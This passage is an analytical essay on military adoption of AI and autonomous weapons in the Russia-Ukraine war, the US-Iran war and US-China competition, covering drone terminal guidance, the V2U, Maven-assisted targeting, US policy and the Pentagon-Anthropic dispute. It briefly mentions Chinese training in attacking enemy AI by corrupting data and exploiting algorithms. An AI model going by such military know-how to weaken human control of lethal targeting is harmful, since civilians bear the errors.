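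Drones controlled by cable show that jamming does not force an army to hand over control to software. A pilot using a cable has more control than one using terminal guidance, because the pilot can still break off the attack if a civilian appears. Jamming creates strong pressure to let software choose targets only when a cable would be too short or too heavy and nobody can pick a target before the drone arrives. Such missions are fewer than talk of an unavoidable move to autonomy suggests, but they include most attacks on mobile targets far behind the front.

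### From garages to mass production

In 2024 Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones they bought in 2025, or about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025). That goal was unpublished, and no count has shown whether Ukraine reached it. In August 2026, Steckler wrote that many first-person-view drones used some AI but that most were still only as effective as their pilots.

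Ukraine also approved new equipment quickly, clearing 140 drone designs for service in the first nine months of 2024. Two-week approvals are less worrying for terminal guidance than for a weapon that searches for targets, because with terminal guidance a pilot has already chosen what to hit.

Russia's best example is the Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood. Civilian engineers and volunteers designed it in small workshops, and it was first reported in combat in May 2024. The state then paid to expand production. The drone originally cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for the Lancet, an established Russian attack drone. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets.

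All mass-produced Molniyas carry basic terminal guidance. After the operator locks on to a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background. It cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. The operator's choice is therefore the only safeguard against attacking the wrong kind of vehicle, and it works only while the software keeps following the chosen vehicle.

Russian commanders did not lead this change. Many had gained their experience in earlier wars and adapted slowly, and officers who understood drones sometimes had to work against their own institutions. Volunteers set up drone schools in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. The defence ministry copied them in August 2024 by creating Rubicon, a unit that fights and trains others, and in 2025 it established a separate branch for unmanned systems. Ukraine had followed much the same path a year earlier,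 which strengthens the case that change came from below, but the two countries are not independent examples because each was watching the other.

Official projects did worse. Kronshtadt, a Russian company that depended on government contracts, had been promoting swarms of cooperating drones since 2021. Bondar found no public evidence that it had fielded one, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen any. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Russia has been willing to try half-finished weapons in combat, so the absence of these swarms probably means they did not work.

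### Drones that choose for themselves

Bondar makes the strongest case that an army has repeatedly used an autonomous weapon at the front. The weapon is the V2U, the Russian attack drone on which CSIS's later paper contradicts itself. V2Us that the Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, through which an operator might have communicated with them. Those recovered that October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, but they did have an Nvidia computer, which reportedly ran an object-detection program trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

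A missing modem combined with target-recognition software makes it "likely", in Bondar's word, that a drone chooses its own target. The missing modem alone would not prove this, since a drone could fly without a radio to coordinates that a person had programmed. An incident in May 2025 is weaker evidence. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together, but V2Us still had modems then, so an operator may have been involved. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

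Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has examined recovered drones, estimated that Russia was using up to 30 to 50 V2Us a day in mid-May 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). At that rate Russia would have launched at most about 1,500 a month, a tiny fraction of the drones that Ukraine alone uses. Russia appears to have adopted the loosely bounded V2U on a modest scale and the tightly bounded Molniya in much larger numbers.

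A strike on 6 July 2026 made such weapons international news. A Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both outlets were summarising the same New York Times investigation, so they are not independent sources. Bondar had reported in April that the V2U had caused civilian casualties, which makes it doubtful that the July deaths were the first.

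The details do not fit the headlines well. According to The Insider, Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said that operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station, and that the software chose its exact target only in the last stretch. The makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The tanks at one named petrol station are arguably specific enough to count as a target group that a person selected, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under the American definition. The Zaporizhzhia drone would then be closer to a guided bomb with good target recognition than to a weapon that searches a city for targets on its own.

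The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached the petrol station's tanks, so the fatal error was in its flying and may have had nothing to do with target recognition. People had also chosen to attack the station, where customers and staff were likely to be. Software that worked perfectly would have hit the tanks, perhaps with worse results.

The best-known Ukrainian case is a test near Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer said that ten quadcopters, told to destroy everything they met, had flown towards the front and killed two Russian soldiers. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language account, names the developer as Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. It says that the drones lost contact with their operator when they entered the area,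 and that the Ukrainians later found destroyed equipment and dead soldiers there.

This is still only the maker's claim. The date is also uncertain. Accounts from June 2026 place the test two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but the main counter-offensive in that area took place in 2023. If the test did happen, Ukraine had a crude autonomous weapon by 2024 and did not adopt it widely.

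Reports of swarms need similar care. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (September 2025) reported that three Ukrainian drones had chosen when and how to attack, but a person may already have chosen the target. In January 2026, The Fourth Law's chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated", despite having a commercial reason to praise the technology. Steckler found that swarms still worked under at least one pilot's control.

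LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped", October 2026) described increasing use of AI-guided drones and asked whether decoys could fool them. An army that cannot jam a drone will try to deceive it, but decoys are less effective against a system in which a pilot picks the target, provided the pilot can recognize them.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, with help from the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software grew out of a Pentagon project to search drone video. It now combines information from many sources and helps staff prepare targets for attack. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal long-term programme.

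An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the American government, said that staff had once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, according to Steckler. Image recognition raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. These figures describe how many targets the system could process, and American forces attacked far fewer.

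Suppose fifty officers approve targets in twelve-hour shifts. At 100 targets a day, each officer handles two and can spend six hours on each. At 1,000 a day the time falls to 36 minutes, and at 5,000 to about seven. At the average rate of strikes on Iran, each officer would have an hour and three-quarters per target, which is ample for many targets. But some periods were busier than average, and staff also have to examine targets that are never attacked.

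Time pressure changes what an officer checks. Each target appears on a screen with a location, a picture and a label, and an officer in a hurry can confirm that the picture matches the label. But the officer may have to call another office and wait to find out whether the picture is two years old or the building has changed hands. That call is the easiest step to drop as the queue grows, particularly if the last several hundred targets were sound. An officer still signs off on every strike, but the signature now shows only that nothing on the screen looked wrong.

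One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

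These statements could all be true. Software can process old information as its makers intended and pass the mistake on to a person who has no time to find it. Bad information also led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, long before modern AI, so the error at Minab does not prove that Maven caused the deaths. To show that speed caused them, investigators would need to establish how long the target had been on the list, who had warned against it, and how many other targets the approving officer handled that day.

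CSIS wants the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and commands other weapons, as well as drones and missiles. This would close a gap, because a force could otherwise keep a person in charge of each missile while software chose where all of them went. The broader definition would not have covered Maven as officials describe it, since a person still approved the strikes, however quickly.

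### Technology or choice?

In March 2025 CSIS gave immature technology as the main reason nobody in Ukraine had full autonomy. Some technical limits remained in August 2026, when Steckler reported that the best object-detection programs able to run on small devices performed about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. They could recognise familiar kinds of equipment reasonably well, but had more difficulty telling a wrecked vehicle from a working one or a civilian from a fighter.

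Yet the Russian and Ukrainian armies had access to much the same technology and used it differently. Russia's V2U drone runs on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the same kind of computer carried by the Vector, a German reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses and whose makers insist on keeping people in charge of decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the Vector is unarmed, but a Ukrainian company, ZIR System, was already developing software that would let attack drones find and attack targets inside a set zone without communication. Ukraine's military leaders said that people should decide whether to attack, while Russia went on using the V2U after it had harmed civilians.

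Technology determined how often a machine would choose wrongly, but each army decided how many errors it could accept. Ukraine had more reason to be strict when fighting near its own towns and troops, and it depended on allies who might object, but neither reason is permanent. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. Kempkey and colleagues think the case for replacing people with machines is strongest in long wars where people are scarce. This describes Ukraine well, since its commanders want machines to replace soldiers at the front because Russia has more soldiers.

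Technology hardly limited the pace of American attacks in Iran, since Maven could prepare targets faster than American forces attacked them. Commanders chose to keep human approval, but they also chose how fast to work, and that pace affected the value of the approval.

Ukrainian companies plan to loosen control in small steps. One of them, The Fourth Law, began with guidance for the last stretch of an attack and is working towards a drone that needs only a launch and a point on the map. It would fly out, find its target, drop a bomb and return in radio silence. An army could confine such a drone to a small area and a short time, and could truthfully say that a person had decided to attack, but that person would have decided before any person or machine had seen the target.

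## The United States and China since 2012

The United States and China are preparing for a war with each other but have not had to fight it. Their officers have therefore had more time than Russian and Ukrainian officers to decide how much to leave to machines, but they have less evidence about what works. American politicians and officials have argued over these decisions largely in public, but Chinese leaders have not, so conclusions about China are much less certain.

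### The directive and its revisions

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons on 21 November 2012. Its stated purpose, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could make a weapon attack the wrong target. The Pentagon was mostly regulating weapons it did not yet have, which is some evidence that armed forces can be cautious without outside pressure.

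Some officers thought the rules were stricter than they were. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's anti-drone office, said that policy gave him no authority "to have a human out of the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that he was mistaken. An officer who believes this is unlikely to ask for a weapon that works without a person, so the directive may have restrained the armed forces more than its text required.

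When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that the revision was "not a major policy change". The new version added a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to guide developers through it. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought these additions made approval easier to get, because developers now had a clear procedure to follow.

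President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered the latest update, on 5 June 2026. In it, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells the armed forces to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also tells them to test AI rigorously and ensure that people can monitor and correct it. These instructions conflict whenever rigorous testing would take longer than a commander wants to wait, and the memorandum leaves the Pentagon to decide which matters more.

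The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. It is unclear from the public record whether the Pentagon issued the update or what, if anything, it changed. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senator Ruben Gallego had objected in June that the short deadline left little time to study how new rules might endanger American troops.

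Trump also ordered yearly reviews of the directive. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months, which is a good argument for frequent reviews. But yearly revisions would let officials loosen the rules in steps too small to attract much attention.

American forces may still have no offensive weapon that chooses its own targets. According to Just Security, there were no known reports as of July 2026 that they had deployed one, though the Pentagon has never said they haven't. Just Security also mentions projects that could eventually produce such a weapon, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

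### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced a plan called Replicator to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. By the deadline in August 2025 the Pentagon had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most attritable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

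Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason. Hicks had funded the plan from the services' existing budgets, hoping to move faster by avoiding "new bureaucracy". This gave the services control over how to spend the money. They insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the aircraft. One office then managed the airframe of the Switchblade, a drone that carries its warhead into the target, and another office managed the warhead.

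Besides the bureaucratic problems, American factories could not build drones in large numbers, and units received Replicator's drones without any new doctrine for using them. The Switchblade also performed poorly against jamming in Ukraine, a weakness that limited early testing had not revealed.

Replicator had a named rival, a deadline and the support of the Pentagon's second most senior official, yet the services slowed it down. This supports the view, which Adam Grissom attributes to researchers in the field, that fear of a rival is not enough to make armed forces change. Even if Replicator had fully succeeded, it would have produced fewer autonomous weapons than the plan's name for them suggested, because a Switchblade's operator selects the target. Fielding thousands of Switchblades would have been fast but bounded adoption.

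### Cheap drones and a very large request

In late 2025 the Pentagon replaced Replicator with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which began with $225 million. For the 2027 financial year the administration asked Congress for about $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much, according to CSIS. That would be 3.6% of a total defence request of $1.5 trillion, which is itself about 50% more than the roughly $1 trillion in American defence appropriations in 2026.

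Scharre's objection that no country is spending enough for this to be an arms race is therefore weaker than it was in 2021. The American request would increase spending by far more than the 10% a year that scholars commonly require for an arms race. But Congress may refuse much of it, and an arms race needs at least two participants. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2% in 2025, although that figure leaves out some military spending.

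The best public evidence of which drones the money might buy is Drone Dominance, a Pentagon programme to speed up the American use of drones, in which companies compete for more than $1 billion in contracts. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company working with the British firm Skycutter, won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next competitor. The judges' criteria included ease of use and speed of production. The winning drone trails a fibre-optic cable that keeps its pilot in control, so it needs little autonomy.

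Control cables for drones would be much less useful in a war over Taiwan, because the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, far more than the length of cable that drones in Ukraine usually carry. American drones would also have to find moving ships over a large area while Chinese forces jammed their radio links. The pressure to let software choose targets would therefore be stronger there than on most of the Ukrainian front.

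American forces can buy a simple weapon quickly. In the summer of 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. The design had already worked in other countries' wars, so the Pentagon took less of a risk than it would have with a new kind of swarm.

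The Army hopes to make or buy millions of drones within two or three years. Steckler expects most of them to need an operator, and a much smaller number of larger aircraft to fly and fight with more autonomy. A small drone cannot carry the batteries and computers that the best software needs. An aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, which is meant to accompany crewed fighters, has room for both.

China makes many drone parts. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. Even so, many drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. The Chinese government could therefore slow the American drone programme by stopping exports.

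### Fewer people to check the weapons

Hegseth, the defence secretary since January 2025, has changed how the Pentagon buys weapons as well as how many it wants. The department merged its purchasing offices and abolished a slow committee process for deciding what the services needed. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth then put a single manager in charge of unmanned systems and defences against them. These changes address the divided responsibility that slowed Replicator. But Steckler warns that they give each office more work just after the Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian staff, and that hurried officials may skip technical checks.

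The largest cuts fell on the Pentagon's independent testing office. The services run many of their own tests, and this office checks that the tests are realistic and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 the office lost 80% of its budget and most of its staff. Two former directors said these cuts could leave troops with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

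Testing can take too long for software that changes every few weeks. After an urgent request from commanders in 2011, the US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, a pilotless helicopter. It flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to retire it five years later. However, several accidents grounded the Fire Scout in 2020 even after six years of tests, so it is hard to argue that less testing would have been enough.

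Hegseth said the 2025 cuts were meant to remove duplication and save money. Fear of China may have made the cuts easier to defend, but domestic pressures seem to have been the main cause, as with the V-22 Osprey's missing tests.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to buy and use robotic weapons across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants the people who fight with drones to work directly with the companies that make them. A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, a former marine and energy trader who had been running a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

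*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a timetable that West and Strasiser set out on 30 November. The services were to receive orders on new robotics careers by 4 December. The team will consult Congress on the command's legal powers by the end of December, and the Pentagon will propose a four-star commander to Trump by 7 January 2027. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It needs legislation to work as planned, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

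The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and keep them supplied, while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission does not mention how much autonomy a weapon may have, so the command could fulfil it mostly with piloted drones, despite its name.

A separate command may still face resistance from the services. Naval aviation did badly under the separate Royal Air Force and well under a bureau inside the US Navy, so separation seems to matter less than whether an organisation's leaders want the new weapon and have control over money and careers.

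Hegseth's plan only partly addresses careers. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own part of the command. If the services also keep control of promotion, ambitious officers will still need to please admirals and generals who rose by commanding ships, squadrons or armoured units. The Army has begun to create AI and robotics careers, but Steckler thinks they will produce too few people because the AI officers need graduate-level qualifications and the robotics technicians will serve only in brigades and larger units.

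Special Operations Command is a more encouraging precedent. Congress created it in the 1980s because the services had neglected their commandos, and gave it its own budget for specialised equipment. The services still supply its people. It has lasted nearly forty years, but it complements conventional forces and rarely threatens to replace them. A command that sought money for drones instead of fighter jets would face more opposition.

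Some rivalry is therefore likely, and Harvey Sapolsky would welcome it. But the command may hide the weaknesses of autonomous weapons and its rivals may exaggerate them, so Congress will need an independent assessment. The testing office would normally provide one, so cutting that office just before creating the command makes competition between the services less useful.

Centralisation can also fail without rivalry. A single office has managed the F-35 for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001, and the programme still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in extra costs.

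### Restraints from Congress

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the yearly defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. Committee members largely approved of autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. But they tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon had left vague since 2012.

Under the draft, a weapon would have to let people supervise it, intervene and end an attack. It would also have to send its operators enough data to monitor it, revert to manual control if something goes wrong, and record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The testing office would have to confirm that weapons work against an enemy trying to defeat them, although the administration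 wanted to cut most of that office's funding.

Read strictly, these rules would restrict autonomous weapons more than the directive does. Nobody can supervise or stop a drone that has flown beyond radio contact, so the draft could prohibit the very weapons that jamming makes most sought after. The senators probably did not intend that, since they wrote favorably about autonomous weapons. They may have meant only that operators must be able to intervene when a link exists. The Pentagon's lawyers would have a strong reason to prefer this weaker reading.

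Politicians of both parties support some restraint. The draft largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such systems need legislative oversight "at a minimum" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). In June the draft had not yet reached the full Senate, and both houses still had to agree on a final text before it could become law. The public record does not show whether the rules on autonomous weapons survived those stages.

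### The dispute with Anthropic

Private companies develop most advanced AI, so they can also try to limit its military use. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to remove its safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm.

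Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current frontier AI is not reliable enough to run them. The company was willing to adapt its rules for other military work.

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide, within the law, how to use a weapon. Trump adopted the same view in NSPM-11, which tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or block its use when troops depend on it. This is a serious argument, because a commander should not discover during a battle that a supplier has switched off a system over a disagreement about its terms of use.

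Both positions could be right, because a government can have the authority to use a tool that does not yet work. Good test results would be the strongest answer to Anthropic, but they depend on the kind of independent testing that the Pentagon had reduced.

The dispute had little immediate effect on weapons. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Steckler writes that models able to reason still make decisions far too slowly when run on a drone's small computer. Such models matter more in software that recommends targets, where Claude was already helping staff during the war on Iran.

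NSPM-11 orders an end to contracts with AI companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy, though officials can grant exceptions for up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the order somewhat more broadly, as covering AI companies that want to limit government use.

Shortly before the dispute, *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) offered a theory that helps explain it. Governments want companies to be skilled, which usually means leaving them alone, but they also want to control what the companies produce. When technology changes quickly and foreign competition is mild, governments should rely on voluntary guidelines. When competition is strong and technology changes slowly, they should build up their own expertise.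 When technology changes quickly and competition is strong, they should impose strict rules on companies and punish those that disobey.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits this last prediction well. It also shows that strong government control does not necessarily lead to tighter limits on weapons, since Hegseth used that control to remove a limit that a company had set.

### Rules from the United Nations

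Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting international rules (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to write the text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

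This decision is unlikely to restrain the United States or China before late 2028, and it may not do so even then, because any member can block a text it dislikes. The delay also gives armed forces time to field weapons that they will later be reluctant to give up.

Governments may also agree on a rule while meaning different things by it. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover very little. Under its definition, a weapon counts only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started and it can develop beyond what its makers expected. The ban would probably allow a drone that hunts for tanks for an hour and then lands.

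The American government has preferred voluntary promises. In 2023 it published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China had not.

### What a major war would change

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI in the United States into eight groups and asks which would disappear in an all-out war with an equal opponent. The table summarises the answers.

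| Barrier | Example in peacetime | Likely effect of an all-out war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the best recognition software | More money and talent, but the hardest problems remain |
| Culture | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Resistance at first, then change as losses mount |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices managed parts of the same drone | Much faster decisions |
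| Politics | Congress protects old equipment and the jobs it supports | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | Batteries and motors come from China | Higher output, but missing parts stay missing |
| Testing | The Fire Scout took six years to clear | Shorter tests, with some minimum of reliability |
| Integration | Units lack doctrine, training and ways to share airspace | Remains slow and complicated |
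| Human oversight | Pilots waited up to an hour for permission to strike in Afghanistan | Faster approval, but commanders keep their authority for now |

Steckler expects such a war to push the United States towards large numbers of cheap, fairly simple drones, as happened in Ukraine. Commanders would reject weapons that put their own troops at unacceptable risk, and factories could not build enough complicated weapons. If so, even a desperate war might at first lead to fast but bounded adoption.

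American wars support some parts of this forecast better than others. In the Second World War, the B-29 bomber entered production before testing was complete, and engine problems destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did. Commanders accepted the danger to their crews because they wanted the bomber badly. In Iraq, by contrast, the Pentagon took years to deliver vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, although hundreds of troops were dying. A war removes barriers only if the people in charge feel threatened, and a limited war far from home may not have that effect.

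Two of the eight barriers, testing and human oversight, are meant to prevent mistakes. Others, such as divided offices and missing batteries, slow adoption without making weapons any safer. Steckler wants to keep testing and oversight but modernise them. If a government removed all eight barriers in a crisis, each removal would speed up adoption, but the loss of control over weapons would come mainly from removing these two.

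### China's plans for "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese leaders expect AI to change warfare as much as computer networks did. They describe military modernisation as three overlapping stages. Mechanisation supplies tanks, ships and aircraft; "informatization" connects them; and "intelligentization" adds AI. In a 2019 white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". At the Communist Party congress in 2022, Xi Jinping promised to speed up the development of unmanned and intelligent forces.

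The doctrine concerns command at least as much as weapons. Chinese military writers hope that AI will combine reports from many sensors, predict what an enemy will do and help a commander decide before the enemy does. Such help would appeal to an army that has not fought a major war since 1979. Official Chinese publications have long criticised the "five incapables", the inability of some officers to judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Giving such officers advice from software might seem safer than relying on their own judgement.

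Purchase records show that China is spending substantial sums on military AI, but they reveal little about how tightly it restricts its weapons. CSET's 2021 study *Harnessed Lightning* examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts from 2020, which covered drones, intelligence analysis, maintenance and other uses. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a CSET study by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, examined more than 2,800 contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that many universities and younger private firms were winning work alongside the state-owned arms companies. This suggests that China can draw on its civilian industry, one of the conditions Ding considers important. But the most sensitive purchases are secret, and a notice for a "target recognition system" does not reveal whether a person must approve each attack.

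Exercises and parades are weaker evidence still. During a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese troops showed journalists a robot dog with a rifle on its back, which a soldier operated by remote control. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included large underwater drones and uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with fighters. China's leaders choose what to display, and observers cannot tell from these displays whether ordinary units can use the equipment or how it behaves when an enemy jams it.

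Steckler mentions reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms and attacking its data centres. If these reports are right, Chinese officers take American AI seriously but also think it is fragile. China could respond to American autonomous weapons by deceiving them, which may be cheaper than building comparable ones.

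Chinese officers and defence researchers have also published doubts about their own technology. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. Their writers worried about poor data, weak sensors and communications, attacks on software, and AI whose decisions people could not explain or trust. Many thought China was behind the United States. American officers express similar concerns in surveys. Writers seeking more research funding have an incentive to stress such problems, but censors have little reason to encourage false admissions of weakness.

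Concern about the Party's control is harder to document. The armed forces belong to the Communist Party rather than the state, and political officers share authority with commanders. The military's newspaper has published articles arguing that AI should support human commanders, not replace them. If distrustful rulers prefer weapons that headquarters can direct, Xi is a likely example, because he has removed many senior officers since 2023, including some who ran weapons purchases.

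The Chinese evidence supports only modest conclusions. China is investing heavily, its officers know about the reliability problems, and no public evidence shows that it has used weapons in combat that select human or vehicle targets on their own. Outsiders cannot reliably count its autonomous weapons, and they know even less about how China tests and approves them or who chooses the targets.

### Each other or their own politics?

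American and Chinese officials both say they are responding to a rival, and each side's plans would be smaller without the other. Chinese interest in military AI grew after 2014, when the Pentagon announced a strategy to regain its technological lead partly through autonomy. Hicks designed Replicator with China in mind. In NSPM-11, the White House accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

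Domestic politics explains the details better. The services decided what Replicator bought, and the quarrel with Anthropic was over who may set limits. Even the lesson Hegseth drew when announcing the new command came from Ukraine. Neither country's timetable follows the other's progress. China's main military deadlines are 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army, and 2035 and the middle of the century, which are also the Party's dates for modernising the whole country. The American command's target of 1 October 2027 is the first day of a financial year.

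The evidence of a race would be stronger if either country loosened human control soon after news about the other. For example, if the Pentagon waived its senior review within months of learning that China had fielded a hunting swarm, competition would be the most likely cause. No such change is public on either side. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi even agreed on one form of restraint, that people, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

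Actions taken for domestic reasons can alarm a rival. Chinese planners can read that the Pentagon has asked for $54 billion for autonomous warfare, is creating a command for it and has cut its testing office. They cannot be sure that Congress will grant the money, or that most of it will go to remotely piloted drones. American planners face the same problem when they watch a military parade in Beijing. Each side may therefore prepare for weapons that the other has not decided to build, which will give the other more reason to build them.
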